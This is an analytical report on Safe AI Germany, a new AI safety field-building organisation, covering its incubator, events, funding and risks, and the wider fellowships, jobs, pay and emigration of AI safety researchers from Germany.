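The people who wanted a national body mostly had practical reasons. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, wrote that a German AI safety day would be hard to hold without an organisation behind it, and he also wanted material in German. Tzu Kit Chan, who advises SAIGE, compared Germany with Australia and New Zealand, where a mid-career professional may live far from the nearest group. Germany is much more compact, but even a city as large as Hamburg doesn't seem to have an AI safety group.

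SAIGE divided its plans into two phases. The first, which it could carry out with very little money, includes a research incubator, the Pivot Track programme for professionals, online events and basic help for local groups. The second depends on funding and includes a retreat for group leaders every six months, hackathons, a national conference called SAIGE Day, and shared software to reduce local organisers' administrative work. SAIGE also wants to register as an association (e.V.), which would let it sign contracts and employ people in its own name.

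Much of this resembles the AI safety work that EA Germany planned for 2024 and then dropped, including the outreach to professionals. EA Germany had several employees but also many other programmes. SAIGE had one full-time worker and opened the Pivot Track on 2 February, about a month after it started, and having nothing else to run probably helped.

### Whether Germany has untapped talent

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) begins its argument with graduates, saying that 35 per cent of master's degrees in Germany are in STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). That is the highest share in the EU, where the average is 25 per cent. SAIGE credits the figures to Destatis, the Federal Statistical Office, but doesn't say which year they cover. By this measure, German graduates are unusually technical, but the 35 per cent includes chemists and civil engineers as well as people who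 could easily move into machine learning.

SAIGE also claims that virtually none of the best of these graduates go into AI safety. It gives no count, but this is almost certainly true. It would also be true of any other country, because the field is so small. McAleese estimated it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025. Even if one in ten of them had come from Germany, that would be 110 people, or about one for every 2,700 of the roughly 300,000 STEM students SAIGE counts in a year. To show that Germany does unusually badly, SAIGE would have to compare the share of its graduates who enter the field with the share in countries such as France or the Netherlands. Nobody seems to have done this.

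SAIGE says that graduates go into traditional industries "simply because they lack the context and infrastructure" to work on AI safety. There are other explanations. By SAIGE's count, mechanical engineering alone employs 1.3 million people in Germany. It can offer a permanent contract close to home, while AI safety often offers newcomers a short fellowship with far more applicants than places. Robert Kralisch, an organiser of AI Safety Camp who supports SAIGE, wrote that German culture discourages people from taking risks with their careers. He saw this as a reason for a strong national organisation, but it also suggests that better information alone will change few people's minds.

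Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a researcher who applied to mentor for SAIGE, made a more useful distinction between people who move abroad for AI safety work, people who settle for different work where they live, and people who never hear that the field exists. A talk or an introductory course can help the last group. The others already know about AI safety, and many of them need a job in Germany, which SAIGE can't give them.

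Applications are better evidence of interest in the work than a large pool of graduates who could do it. AI Safety Collab's two German cohorts had 118 and 83 applicants, so there was some demand, in the hundreds rather than the thousands. SAIGE's launch had 148 registrations by 2 February and nearly 300 in the end, which is a lot for a new organisation, but BlueDot Impact co-hosted it and anyone in the world could join. The registration figures would be far more informative if SAIGE published how many registrants lived in Germany and how many were new to the field.

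SAIGE also argues that Germany matters politically, saying it was the swing vote in the final stages of the EU AI Act. If so, having more people in Berlin and Brussels who understand advanced AI would be valuable. That supports SAIGE's policy work, but it has little to do with the number of engineers.

### The incubator

The incubator is SAIGE's main programme, adapted from the one at AI Safety Saarland. *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, a listing with an AI-generated description, outlines an intensive two-week introduction to AI safety, which people with relevant coursework can skip, followed by a project with a mentor. Participants spend about eight hours a week on the project and present their work at milestones. The spring round ran from April to July, with an optional extension.

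The Foresight Institute describes the incubator as a three-month online programme. After the introduction, participants have about 11 weeks, or 88 hours, for project work. This is much more time than most people put into an introductory course, and enough for a small experiment or a policy brief, but seldom enough for a beginner to finish a publishable paper. Manon Kempermann runs the technical side, and a lawyer with more than 15 years' experience advising governments runs a separate governance track. SAIGE also planned a talk every two weeks for participants, with spare places open to the public.

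The dates roughly follow the German summer semester. Participants had to apply by 22 March, when most students were still on semester break, so anyone who first heard about AI safety at the Saarland group's kick-off on 16 April was too late to apply. The project ended in July, when many students have exams, so the extension was probably useful.

SAIGE received 69 "mentorship applications" for the spring round, meaning applications from people who wanted to be mentors. It accepted 22, or 32 per cent, because it lacked the capacity for more. Prospective mentors had to apply by 26 February, and SAIGE's advisers helped to review the projects they proposed. Participants could apply only from 2 March, and still had a week left when *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)* reported the 69 applications on 15 March. An update from February gives the number of mentorship applications received by then as 22, which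 matches the number later accepted only by coincidence.

Żurek had found that the field lacks senior people who could mentor, so it is encouraging that 69 people offered to supervise beginners for a new, unfunded programme. However, SAIGE doesn't say how experienced its applicants were or where they lived. Someone who has recently finished a fellowship can usefully help a beginner choose a manageable question and notice mistakes in code, but this does little about the shortage of senior researchers.

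SAIGE does not seem to have published how many people took part, how many finished a project or what they did afterwards. If each mentor took one to four people, there would have been 22 to 88 participants, but this is only a guess. The incubator is listed as a recurring opportunity, though SAIGE doesn't appear to have announced an autumn round.

SAIGE's career results, when it reports them, will depend heavily on how it defines success. It counts permanent and temporary jobs, contract work, fellowships such as MATS, and founding a new organisation, as well as unpaid contributions such as advising policymakers or giving educational talks. Someone who gives a talk at their old school could therefore count the same as someone who joins the UK's AI Security Institute. Unpaid work can be important, especially in policy, but SAIGE should report it separately from jobs.

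### The Pivot Track, events and a Berlin residency

The Pivot Track is for people with a career in another field. SAIGE offers them contacts and guidance through partners, including High Impact Professionals, a non-profit that helps experienced people move into work with more social impact. The track had received 43 applications by late February. EA Germany, by comparison, received 99 applications for career conversations in all of 2024, across all EA causes. It is unclear how many of the 43 applicants lived in Germany or what SAIGE did for them.

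Successif, the careers organisation that Patrick Gruban joined after EA Germany, agreed to run workshops for SAIGE, the first on 11 March. SAIGE also hopes to hold an in-person workshop for 40 to 50 people. Using existing advisers is sensible for an organisation with hardly any staff, but it means SAIGE mainly contributes by finding suitable people, some of whom would have found the advisers anyway.

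SAIGE held an hour-long launch on Zoom on 4 March. BlueDot Impact's *Launch* lists 15 minutes about SAIGE, three ten-minute conversations in small groups and ten minutes of announcements. A later online discussion about countries such as Germany in an AI race dominated by the United States and China filled up with 150 registrations (Safe AI Germany's *AI Middle Powers*). A 90-minute careers talk by Chan on 17 June had 124 (Safe AI Germany's *Some useful intuitions if you care about your AI Safety career*). SAIGE opens most events to people worldwide, so these figures are a better measure of its reach than of demand in Germany.

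The first in-person session gives a better idea of local interest. Safe AI Germany's event page, *Talent Needs in AI Safety*, lists 85 guests for a talk at the Foresight Institute in Berlin by Tilman Räuker, co-director of Pivotal Research and an adviser to SAIGE. That is about twice as many as AI Safety Berlin had for Markov's talk in early 2025, though the two organisations probably drew on many of the same people.

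SAIGE also plans a residential fellowship in Berlin. Participants would see each other every day and could go to the city's meetups and coworking days, which could give them local contacts that an online programme seldom provides. The dates, number of places and budget don't seem to be public. ML4Good spends about €1,500 per participant on a camp of just over a week, so a fellowship lasting months would be far more expensive than SAIGE's current programmes.

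The organisers of the failed Berlin Hub advised others to find residents before looking for a building. SAIGE is in a better position than they were, because it can invite people who have done well in the incubator. It could also start by renting a few rooms for a month.

### The European Frontier AI Safety Day

SAIGE's largest event is the 2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day, co-hosted with the Foresight Institute. Wang was still raising money for it in July. In her appeal, Safe AI Germany's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, she expected about 230 people and promised talks by European researchers and policy experts, parallel workshops, a display of projects from the incubator, and a closing panel on Europe's new AI security institutes.

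The panel was timely because the German government had just decided to set up its own institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal decision to 8 June and describes the institute's scope as unsettled. The institute is separate from SAIGE, despite the similar names. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, it will analyse the abilities and risks of AI models and work with similar bodies abroad.

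SAIGE also held an evening event about the institute with the Hertie AI Policy Initiative. *An AI Safety and Prosperity Institute for Germany?* lists a speaker from Bitkom and a researcher on AI and jobs, who were to discuss whether the institute should also study AI's economic effects. The event was full. It is a good example of what a national organisation can add, because an international course provider would have little reason to organise it.

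Wang hoped the larger event would build trust between researchers and policymakers, help people notice duplicated or missing work, and introduce newcomers to employers and mentors. She also hoped it would make AI safety a more credible subject in Germany, and so increase the political will to staff the new institutes properly. Most of these effects are very hard to measure, but SAIGE could track the results of the introductions by asking newcomers a few months later whether anyone they met had offered them a job or a project.

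SAIGE's forecast of 230 attendees was reasonable. Zurich's first AI Safety Day in 2025 had more than 200 participants from over 20 organisations, according to *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026), the announcement of its successor. The Zurich organisers say that others in Europe are copying the format and that 80 per cent of participants left with concrete next steps, though they don't say how many took them. SAIGE doesn't seem to have published attendance or results for its own event.

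### Money and staff

Wang paid for SAIGE herself at first, and it was still entirely self-funded in mid-March, after the launch and shortly before the incubator began. Kempermann had agreed to start as a volunteer, which let Wang reduce the budget.

SAIGE's first appeal was on Manifund, a website where people can fund individual projects and get their money back if a project doesn't reach its minimum. SAIGE's minimum was originally $50,000, but Austin Chen of Manifund lowered it to $5,000 at Wang's request when he approved the project. The lower minimum shows how far the project was from secure funding, since $5,000 would pay a full-time employee in Germany for a month or two at most. At least two donors described their own gifts as small. Marcel Steimke, an experienced field-builder, thought the appeal was meant to give SAIGE enough time to convince larger funders.

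That seems to have partly worked. BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation (GTR Foundation), a Berlin non-profit, supported the European Frontier AI Safety Day. A separate Manifund request for venue and catering funding had attracted no offers by 6 July. In September, GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million* listed SAIGE among the organisations the foundation had supported, but didn't give the amount or say whether the money was only for the event.

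The €50 million is for AI risk work in general over the next three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Non-profit projects have been able to apply since 14 September. SAIGE is an obvious candidate, and a large funder in Berlin could help it avoid the dependence on CEA that Allgaier described at EA Germany.

Wang was SAIGE's only full-time worker for the first six months. Johannes Koch has since joined her. SAIGE also relied on volunteers, including a translation team of 12. It acknowledges its core team is relatively new to AI safety. Its advisers include a former director of ENAIS and the founder of AI Safety Aachen.

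Nearly all the published opinions of SAIGE come from people who want it to succeed. Dozens of them commented on the funding page, including Chan, who was already an adviser, Joschka Braun, who had volunteered as a speaker and mentor, and Pip Foweraker, who had helped with the budget. Several others said they knew Wang personally. Austin Chen, who hadn't spoken to her, took the range of supporters as some evidence that SAIGE would do well. Their support is evidence that Wang is good at winning people over, which matters in this job.

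Kazuki Kimura's comment is more informative because he could compare SAIGE with AI Safety Tokyo, which he runs and which had struggled for years to expand. He was shocked by how much SAIGE had done after starting with one person. He was also a donor, and his comment is about the amount of activity. None of the comments describes a participant who got a job through SAIGE.

### The risks SAIGE named

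Safe AI Germany set out three ways it could fail, with a response to each. The most immediate was its dependence on Wang. If she burned out or became ill, the organisation could lose momentum before it could run without her. EA Germany found in 2024 that illness is a real risk for a small team. SAIGE budgeted for a technical lead, a governance lead, a communications manager and an operations specialist, but had no money for them at the time. Koch's arrival and Kempermann's work on the incubator help, but Wang was still responsible for the strategy, venue, speakers, partners and fundraising for the European Frontier AI Safety Day, and had hired help only for operations.

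SAIGE also worried that its participants might not be good enough for MATS or the major AI safety organisations. If so, they would return to ordinary technology jobs, and SAIGE would have had almost no counterfactual effect. It proposed to select applicants more strictly by testing their technical ability and interviewing them about their values.

Strict selection would probably get a higher share of participants into jobs but, as at ML4Good, it favours people who would have entered the field anyway. It would also not create more vacancies. SAIGE might achieve more with able people who have no contacts in AI safety, even if fewer of them succeed. It could check this by recording what each applicant planned to do if rejected and contacting those it rejected a year later.

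The last risk is the word *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security. SAIGE feared that German engineers would associate it with ISO 26262 (a safety standard for electronics in cars), inspections by the testing body TÜV, or data protection, and might dismiss AI safety as dull compliance work. English has a milder version of the problem. For example, The Decoder's article calls the government's institute both a "Safety" and a "Security" institute.

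SAIGE's approach is to start with ideas engineers already respect, such as reliability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), then introduce the risks of advanced AI. This suits someone who already tests braking systems. It could disappoint people who expect the same standards of proof, because researchers can't yet formally verify that a large language model will behave safely. SAIGE doesn't seem to have tested the approach, but it could do so by advertising the same talk under two titles and comparing who registers.

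### A national organisation or a European network

Another proposal is a distributed European network. Local groups would develop into national organisations, which would later create an international one. Starting locally is an easy way to test demand, because someone who can't interest people in one city will probably struggle with a whole country. The international body would share resources and fund new groups, especially in countries with no national organisation, much as CEA does for effective altruism.

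ENAIS is the closest thing Europe has to this body. It connects organisers and runs the AI Safety Collab course, but it has no money even to pay the course's moderators, so it cannot fund groups across the continent.

The distributed plan also needs strong national organisations, so the disagreement is mainly about what to build first. SAIGE launched national programmes within weeks, although it took its incubator from Saarland and consulted the Aachen and Saarland groups early on. Waiting for the groups to form a federation would have given them more control, but it would also have taken time from student organisers who often leave after a year or two. The federation would still have needed someone to raise money and sign contracts.

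The case for a national body is strongest for work that depends on German conditions, such as programmes that follow the semester, material in German and events about the government's new institute. It is weaker for general online talks and introductions, which BlueDot's paid staff can provide. Some national activities may also attract too few people. EA Germany supported nearly 30 groups, but its last retreat for group leaders had only about 20 applications. There are far fewer AI safety groups, and if ten of them sent two people each, SAIGE's retreat would have 20 people. A retreat shared with Switzerland and Austria might work better.

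National borders also matter less in some parts of Germany than in others. Saarbrücken is closer to Paris, where CeSIA is based, than to Berlin. A student in Saarbrücken might get more from a good contact in France than from a residency in Berlin.

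## Fellowships, jobs and where people from Germany end up

People from Germany often spend at least a few months abroad in the final steps of getting into AI safety. MATS and Pivotal Research run their fellowships mainly in Berkeley and London. AI Safety Camp is the exception because it is remote and part-time.

### How the programmes choose people

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions describes the process. Applicants described their background and chose the kinds of research that interested them, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to individual mentors, and the mentors ranked their applicants.

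For empirical research, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they had applied for. Someone from a distant field with otherwise perfect marks would get 80 out of 100. This puts the mechanical engineers SAIGE hopes to recruit at a disadvantage, and is a good reason to do a small AI safety project before applying.

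MATS offered each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, $12,000 for computing power, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows worked in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on their mentor. The autumn round began on 28 September and is based in Berkeley and London, according to MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026). About three-quarters of fellows continue with a funded extension of six to 12 months.

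Pivotal Research is even more selective, typically accepting around 3 per cent of applicants, which implies about 800 applications for a group of 25. The main form takes most people less than an hour, and each mentor's section takes another 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants do a video interview, a task for the mentor they want to work with and a personal interview. Fellows then spend nine weeks at LISA, the shared office in London, and meet weekly with their mentor and a research manager. An earlier round offered a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and £2,000 for accommodation, and allowed remote participation only in exceptional circumstances, according to Pivotal's announcement, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

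At AI Safety Camp, people with some research experience propose projects, and the organisers decide which to run. The project leads then choose their own teams, so beginners apply to join a specific project. The 2026 camp had 27 projects and expected ten hours of work a week from January to April (Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11*). This period includes the winter exams for students in Germany.

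The camp is cheap to run but can't promise participants any money. AI Safety Camp's organisers said in their *Funding case* that they could run 25 projects with $40,000 in donations, but would need $300,000 to pay stipends, with $1,000 going to each team member. A student with a part-time job may still prefer the camp to a better-paid fellowship that requires moving to another country.

### What the programmes say about their alumni

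All three programmes publish career results, but none gives a figure for people from Germany. MATS comes closest, saying that roughly half of its fellows are international. It had trained 446 fellows when it advertised the summer 2026 round, and it says about 80 per cent of alumni work directly on AI safety or security.

The most recent MATS alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Of these, 32 said MATS had helped them improve their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 24 mentioned professional contacts. The employment figures are much less useful. The unsigned analysis gives percentages for each cohort, which together imply that about 95 per cent of 106 respondents were at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a leading AI company, so most people would have to be in both categories. Elsewhere it puts the share at AI safety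 organisations at 50 to 80 per cent or more. According to the analysis, successful alumni were also more likely to answer.

A 2024 MATS survey reached 72 people, 46 per cent of the alumni of its first four programmes. Nearly half said they had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent said they did alignment research independently. Independent researchers could live in Germany most easily, provided someone funds them.

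Another MATS report covers participants in the spring 2024 extension. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, some as independent researchers. But 17 per cent had not found employment by December, and only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so each person affects them considerably. Companies have also hired many more researchers since then.

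Pivotal has 129 alumni from seven rounds. It says that some have joined employers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, GovAI and Google DeepMind, and that others have started PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck. Max Planck is the only German institution it names, and it doesn't say how many alumni went there.

AI Safety Camp reports 43 jobs and ten new organisations. The organisers only count positions they know about, so the true number is probably higher. But a full camp of 40 projects would involve more than 150 people, so 43 jobs over several years is probably a small share of participants. The camp counts two founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, among its alumni, while MATS lists Apollo among the companies founded by its own alumni. Both claims can be true, so adding up the programmes' successes would count some people twice.

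An employer's name doesn't show where its employees live. Apollo is based in London but advertised a job in Washington early in 2026, and other organisations hire people to work from anywhere. To show where alumni from Germany live now, the programmes would need to publish each person's country at application and current country, or at least totals.

### Who hires in Germany

Most of the AI safety jobs that employers in Germany advertised recently were at universities. *Jobs* (2026), a copy of an AI safety jobs board with postings from 20 February to 6 March, includes openings for a research assistant in Bonn, a PhD student in Stuttgart and a postdoctoral researcher in Potsdam. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also advertised PhD positions and research visits in Tübingen, and another copy of that board listed PhD positions in Darmstadt.

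There were fewer jobs outside universities. The Berlin-based think tank interface was looking for a policy researcher to study AI markets and governance in Europe. The salary was €45,600 to €52,800, and the researcher could work remotely within Germany, according to Effective Altruism's *Policy Researcher in AI Systems, Markets & Governance*. Pour Demain, a think tank with offices in several cities, wanted an operations specialist who could be based in Berlin.

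| Employer | Location | Post | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bonn | Bonn | Research assistant, reasoning models and AI safety | 1 |
| University of Stuttgart | Stuttgart | PhD student, AI safety | 1 |
| University of Potsdam | Potsdam | Postdoc, causal inference and explainable AI | 1 |
| Not named | Tübingen | PhD students and visiting researchers, AI safety | At least 2 |
| Not named | Darmstadt | Doctoral researchers, language processing and AI | At least 2 |
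| interface | Berlin, or remote in Germany | Policy researcher | 1 |
| Pour Demain | Berlin, Bern, Brussels or Zurich | Operations specialist | 1 |
| Helsing | Berlin | AI research engineer, AI safety | 1 |

That makes about ten posts, or about six without those in Potsdam, in Darmstadt and at Helsing, whose connection to severe harm from advanced AI is doubtful. Helsing is a defence company, and "AI safety" there may well mean making its own military systems reliable. Its job advert, *AI Research Engineer* (2026), was online from April to June.

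Searching for the words "AI safety" can turn up many more jobs. Inference Jobs' *AI Safety Jobs in München, Bavaria, Germany* advertises 60. They include two at Anthropic for engineers who help business customers use its models, with salaries of €190,000 to €220,000, a remote job based in San Francisco, and one at xAI for a tutor in systems engineering. Someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that Munich is a centre of AI safety.

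The list also leaves out jobs that are already filled and jobs that employers fill without advertising. Florian Mai's alignment team in Bonn, SAIGE and EA Germany all employ or host people whose work would count. The German government's new AI safety and security institute could become a larger employer than any of them, but it is too early to say how many people it will hire or where.

### Germany compared with London and the Bay Area

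The *Jobs* board listed 110 postings over two weeks. Counting those that offered several locations, 22 were for the San Francisco Bay Area, 13 for London and five for a German city. The gap between Germany and the Bay Area depends on a few employers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had seven of the 22 Bay Area postings, mostly in communications, and OpenAI and Anthropic had four each.

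London's lead over Germany shrinks from 13 postings against five to five against four when training programmes and jobs with no direct role in AI research or policy are excluded. Three of London's 13 postings were training programmes, including ARENA, and five were for charities or media work. The other five were at Google DeepMind, GovAI, the AI Security Institute, the British technology ministry and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The one German posting excluded was at the charity Founders Pledge.

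Two weeks is too short to show that Germany has nearly as many jobs as London. The posts also differ in seniority. The British government was hiring a director general for AI and emerging technology, and the AI Security Institute was hiring someone to lead part of a team. The board marks all three German university posts as entry-level, and such posts are usually fixed-term. A newcomer might do well in one of them and then find no senior job nearby.

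Six full-time AI jobs on the board were open to people anywhere in the world, slightly more than were based in Germany. FAR AI and Epoch AI had two each, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and INHR had one each, with INHR's in AI and biology. "Anywhere" can still exclude countries where the organisation cannot employ people, so applicants in Germany may want to ask about this early.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses a much larger dataset: AI safety and security postings from the 80,000 Hours jobs board between March 2023 and March 2026, or about 100 a month. It concentrates on the skills employers want, but counting these postings by city would be far better than relying on a two-week sample. The count would still reflect the judgement of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that runs the board. Its article *Understanding trends in our AI job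 postings* explains that it tries to list only jobs that could help reduce the largest risks from AI, that it surely gets some of these decisions wrong, and that it has become better at finding jobs over time. A small German employer that posts only in German would probably be easy to miss.

### Six careers

The best-known people from Germany have mostly worked abroad. Jan Leike went from Freiburg to the Bay Area, where he has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn went from Tübingen to London and became chief executive of Apollo Research. He had taken part in MATS, and says in the program's advertisement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

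People can build a career in AI safety without doing technical research, as Stefan Torges did. He studied philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science in Magdeburg until 2015, then organised a conference and a political campaign for an animal-rights group and led a charity that raised money from poker players (The Org's *Stefan Torges*). From November 2018 to June 2023 he was director of operations at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which moved from Berlin to London during that time. He later became head of strategic initiatives at the research organisation Forethought, after overseeing more than $20 million in AI safety grants at a foundation, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*. The Org gives his location as London.

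Other people do this work from Germany. Mai has a job at the University of Bonn, where he built his research team and can supervise students and hire assistants. Markov, who spoke at AI Safety Berlin's meetups in 2025, lived in Berlin while working for CeSIA in France, so he needed an employer that would let him work from another country.

Tilman Räuker is harder to assign to one country. He managed technical research at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, before becoming co-director of Pivotal, whose fellowship is in London. He also mentors in Safe AI Germany's incubator, so his work benefits people in both the UK and Germany, wherever he lives.

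These six people are easy to find because they lead organisations or teams, give public talks or have detailed professional profiles. Someone who finished a fellowship in London, returned to Stuttgart and took an ordinary software job would be much harder to find.

### Two organisations that moved to London

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which had coordinated the early German EA groups, moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019. By then its team of six was concentrating on "s-risks", its term for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, especially from conflicts involving advanced AI systems.

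In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation gave two main reasons for the move. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily in London, and it wanted to work with researchers and EA organisations there and in Oxford. It had also concluded from its own report on successful research groups that its researchers should be physically closer together. It expected some of its remote researchers to join the London office the following year.

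The foundation had tried to hire two people in 2019, but one turned the job down and the other left within months. It attributed this to not understanding the roles well enough before advertising them, and did not mention Berlin as a cause. Its research workshops that year better indicate where it found its peers. The Berlin workshop was for junior researchers, while the Bay Area workshop brought together 21 people from leading institutes and companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

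Moving to London was expensive because the foundation lost access to free office space and living costs were much higher than in Berlin. Its budget for 2020 was $994,000 for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees, or about $134,000 each. Some supporters objected to the move and thought the foundation hadn't considered it carefully. The foundation admitted it had sometimes explained the decision badly.

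In March 2020 the foundation's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The announcement (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) gives the same reasons for choosing London. Later that year CLR had about ten full-time-equivalent staff. That is consistent with easier hiring in London, but the foundation had also received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which would have helped it grow in Berlin too. CLR has stayed in Britain, where it is now a charity registered in England and Wales, and it advertised its 2026 summer fellowship in London.

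Pivotal, which began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, made a similar choice in 2024. It moved its fellowship to London, mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. Pivotal Research (2024) told a reader that it wanted fellows to spend the summer among other people in the field. Access to mentors wasn't a big concern, because most fellows would meet them online anyway. Pivotal had also learned from its earlier fellowships that they are a poor way to build a new centre, since they run for only part of the year and most people leave afterwards.

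Pivotal's experience is a warning for SAIGE's planned residency in Berlin, although Berlin already has regular meetups and a few offices where fellows could stay on. Pivotal still saw value in projects outside the main centres and was considering more.

### Why nobody knows how many people leave

Naci Cankaya, a speaker in SAIGE's talk series, wrote under Safe AI Germany's funding appeal that "brain drain has been massive lately". Cankaya may be right but gave no figures, and the careers above and the two relocations are not enough to estimate how many people have left.

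An emigration rate is the share of people living in Germany at a given time who live abroad after a fixed period. The group could be everyone who finished an introductory course there in a given year. Suppose 200 people finish the course, and five years later 40 of them work in AI safety, 24 abroad and 16 in Germany. Then 60 per cent of those working in the field have left Germany, but the 24 who left are only 12 per cent of everyone who finished the course. The first figure is useful to an employer in Berlin that wants to attract people back, and the second to a student who has just finished the course and wants to know how common it is to end up working in AI safety abroad.

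Counting only prominent people would give a third figure. If 12 of the 24 people abroad become well known, perhaps because they work for a famous company, but only two of the 16 in Germany do, then 86 per cent of the well-known people (12 of 14) live abroad, compared with 60 per cent of everyone working in the field. This count would also leave out the other 160 people who finished the course.

Researchers would also have to decide who counts as being from Germany. Jessica Pu Wang was president of the maths society at Durham University in England before she founded SAIGE. A count based on where people went to university might leave her out, while one based on where they do their field-building would include her. Counting by university would also include foreign students in Tübingen, some of whom will go home after their degree whatever they work on. A three-month fellowship in London probably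 shouldn't count as emigration, but one followed by a year's extension might.

No published survey seems to track where people from Germany end up. MATS may soon have better data on its own fellows. Its *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes the organisation's understanding of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The role involves building a reliable record of what fellows do afterwards, which could easily include their location.

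Even a complete record from MATS would be weak evidence of where people from Germany end up. If one in 20 of its 446 fellows came from Germany, that would be about 22 people. If 11 of them now lived abroad, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share living abroad would run from about 31 to 69 per cent. They would also be an unusual group, since most had already been willing to go to Berkeley or London for a fellowship.

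The 68 people who finished AI Safety Collab's German courses in winter 2023 and summer 2024 would be a better place to start. Most took the course online, so they didn't have to move for it, and the organisers know who they are. LinkedIn would show where many of them live now, but the organisers would still have to ask where they lived when the course began.

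## Why people leave Germany, and what lets others stay

Naci Cankaya wrote that "brain drain has been massive lately" and thought funding was the only problem. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez thought that many people don't move abroad but take different work where they live. Both were endorsing Safe AI Germany's appeal for money, which gave them a reason to describe the problem as serious.

Some people leave Germany to work on AI safety elsewhere, for example in London. Others stay but choose an ordinary career, such as a software job in Stuttgart, over AI safety. Some of the usual explanations fit only one of these decisions.

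Studies of AI researchers in general can't show which decision is more common, because they count everyone who works on machine learning, usually by following LinkedIn profiles or the affiliations on conference papers. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers move to Germany in a year and 800 leave, a gain of 200. If 20 of those who left worked on safety and only five of those who arrived did, Germany lost 15 safety researchers, but the total wouldn't show this. The engineer in Stuttgart would count as a success, because Germany kept an AI specialist. General data are more useful for studying things that affect all AI researchers, such as visa rules, than for studying the effect of where a few dozen safety organisations are located.

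### Jobs and colleagues

The simplest explanation for leaving is the shortage of local jobs. With about ten relevant vacancies at a time, a specialist in one kind of safety research may find nothing suitable in Germany for a year or more. Good posts do come up. For example, Ruhr University Bochum advertised a five-year post to start a research group on AI and security, with an application deadline of 5 October 2026. The person hired could supervise newcomers, but the other candidates may wait a long time for a similar post.

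People probably choose London more because it has several employers than because it has more vacancies. In the two-week sample of job postings, London had only one more directly relevant post than Germany. A researcher in London who dislikes a job or reaches the end of a contract can often change employer without moving house, while in Bonn or Tübingen the next job may well be in another city.

A shortage of jobs can drive people out of a city, but it can also result from a shortage of people. The Effective Altruism Foundation moved from Berlin to London partly because it expected to hire more easily there. A new employer in Berlin would need candidates, and they would want there to be a second employer in case the first one failed.

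Mentors are also concentrated abroad, but video calls partly solve this problem. Pivotal expected most of its fellows to meet their mentors online even after it moved the fellowship to London, and 69 people applied to mentor for SAIGE's online incubator. It is harder to make up for a lack of colleagues nearby. The Foresight Institute thinks the value of its offices comes from collaboration between peers and from work outside scheduled events. Foresight has an incentive to say this because it wants people to use its offices, but the Effective Altruism Foundation had reached a similar conclusion.

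The largest new investment in shared space is in California. BlueDot Impact moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated overview of donors. By comparison, AI Safety Berlin's coworking days have had four to 32 people on the guest list.

### Pay

German public employers use collective pay scales. In 2026 BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, advertised a four-year research post in Bonn and put average pay for the grade, E14, at about €78,500 a year. The post concerned AI in vocational education, but a public institute would probably offer an experienced safety researcher similar pay. The Bochum group leader is on grade 14 of the scale the federal states use. New graduates normally start on a lower grade.

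The table compares this with other recent offers. All figures are before tax, and the two fellowship stipends are scaled up to a full year.

| Post | Location | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Policy researcher, interface | Berlin, or remote in Germany | €45,600–52,800 |
| AI researcher, BIBB | Bonn | About €78,500 |
| Engineer for business customers, Anthropic | Munich | €190,000–220,000 |
| Fellow, Pivotal (earlier round) | London | £35,000–46,000 |
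| Fellow, MATS | Berkeley, London or remote | $65,000 |
| Engineer, Survival and Flourishing Corp | Remote, with 2–4 weeks in the Bay Area | $250,000–350,000 |

Survival and Flourishing Corp runs grant rounds for AI safety donors. At $1.15 to the euro, its engineers would earn €217,000 to €304,000, or roughly three to four times the BIBB salary. Someone who moved from Bonn to San Francisco for the lower figure would be worse off only if tax and living costs rose by more than about €139,000 a year. They probably wouldn't rise that much for a single person, but a family that needs a large home and childcare would gain much less.

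London's financial advantage is less clear. Pralle and colleagues say that the UK's AI Security Institute pays better than the rest of the British civil service, but don't give its salaries. A Pivotal stipend is worth less than the BIBB salary even at the full-year rate, and the Effective Altruism Foundation found living costs much higher in London than in Berlin. Both fellowships help with housing, so fellows can manage, but hardly anyone is likely to go to London for a nine-week fellowship because of the money. Pay is a better explanation for a later move to an AI company.

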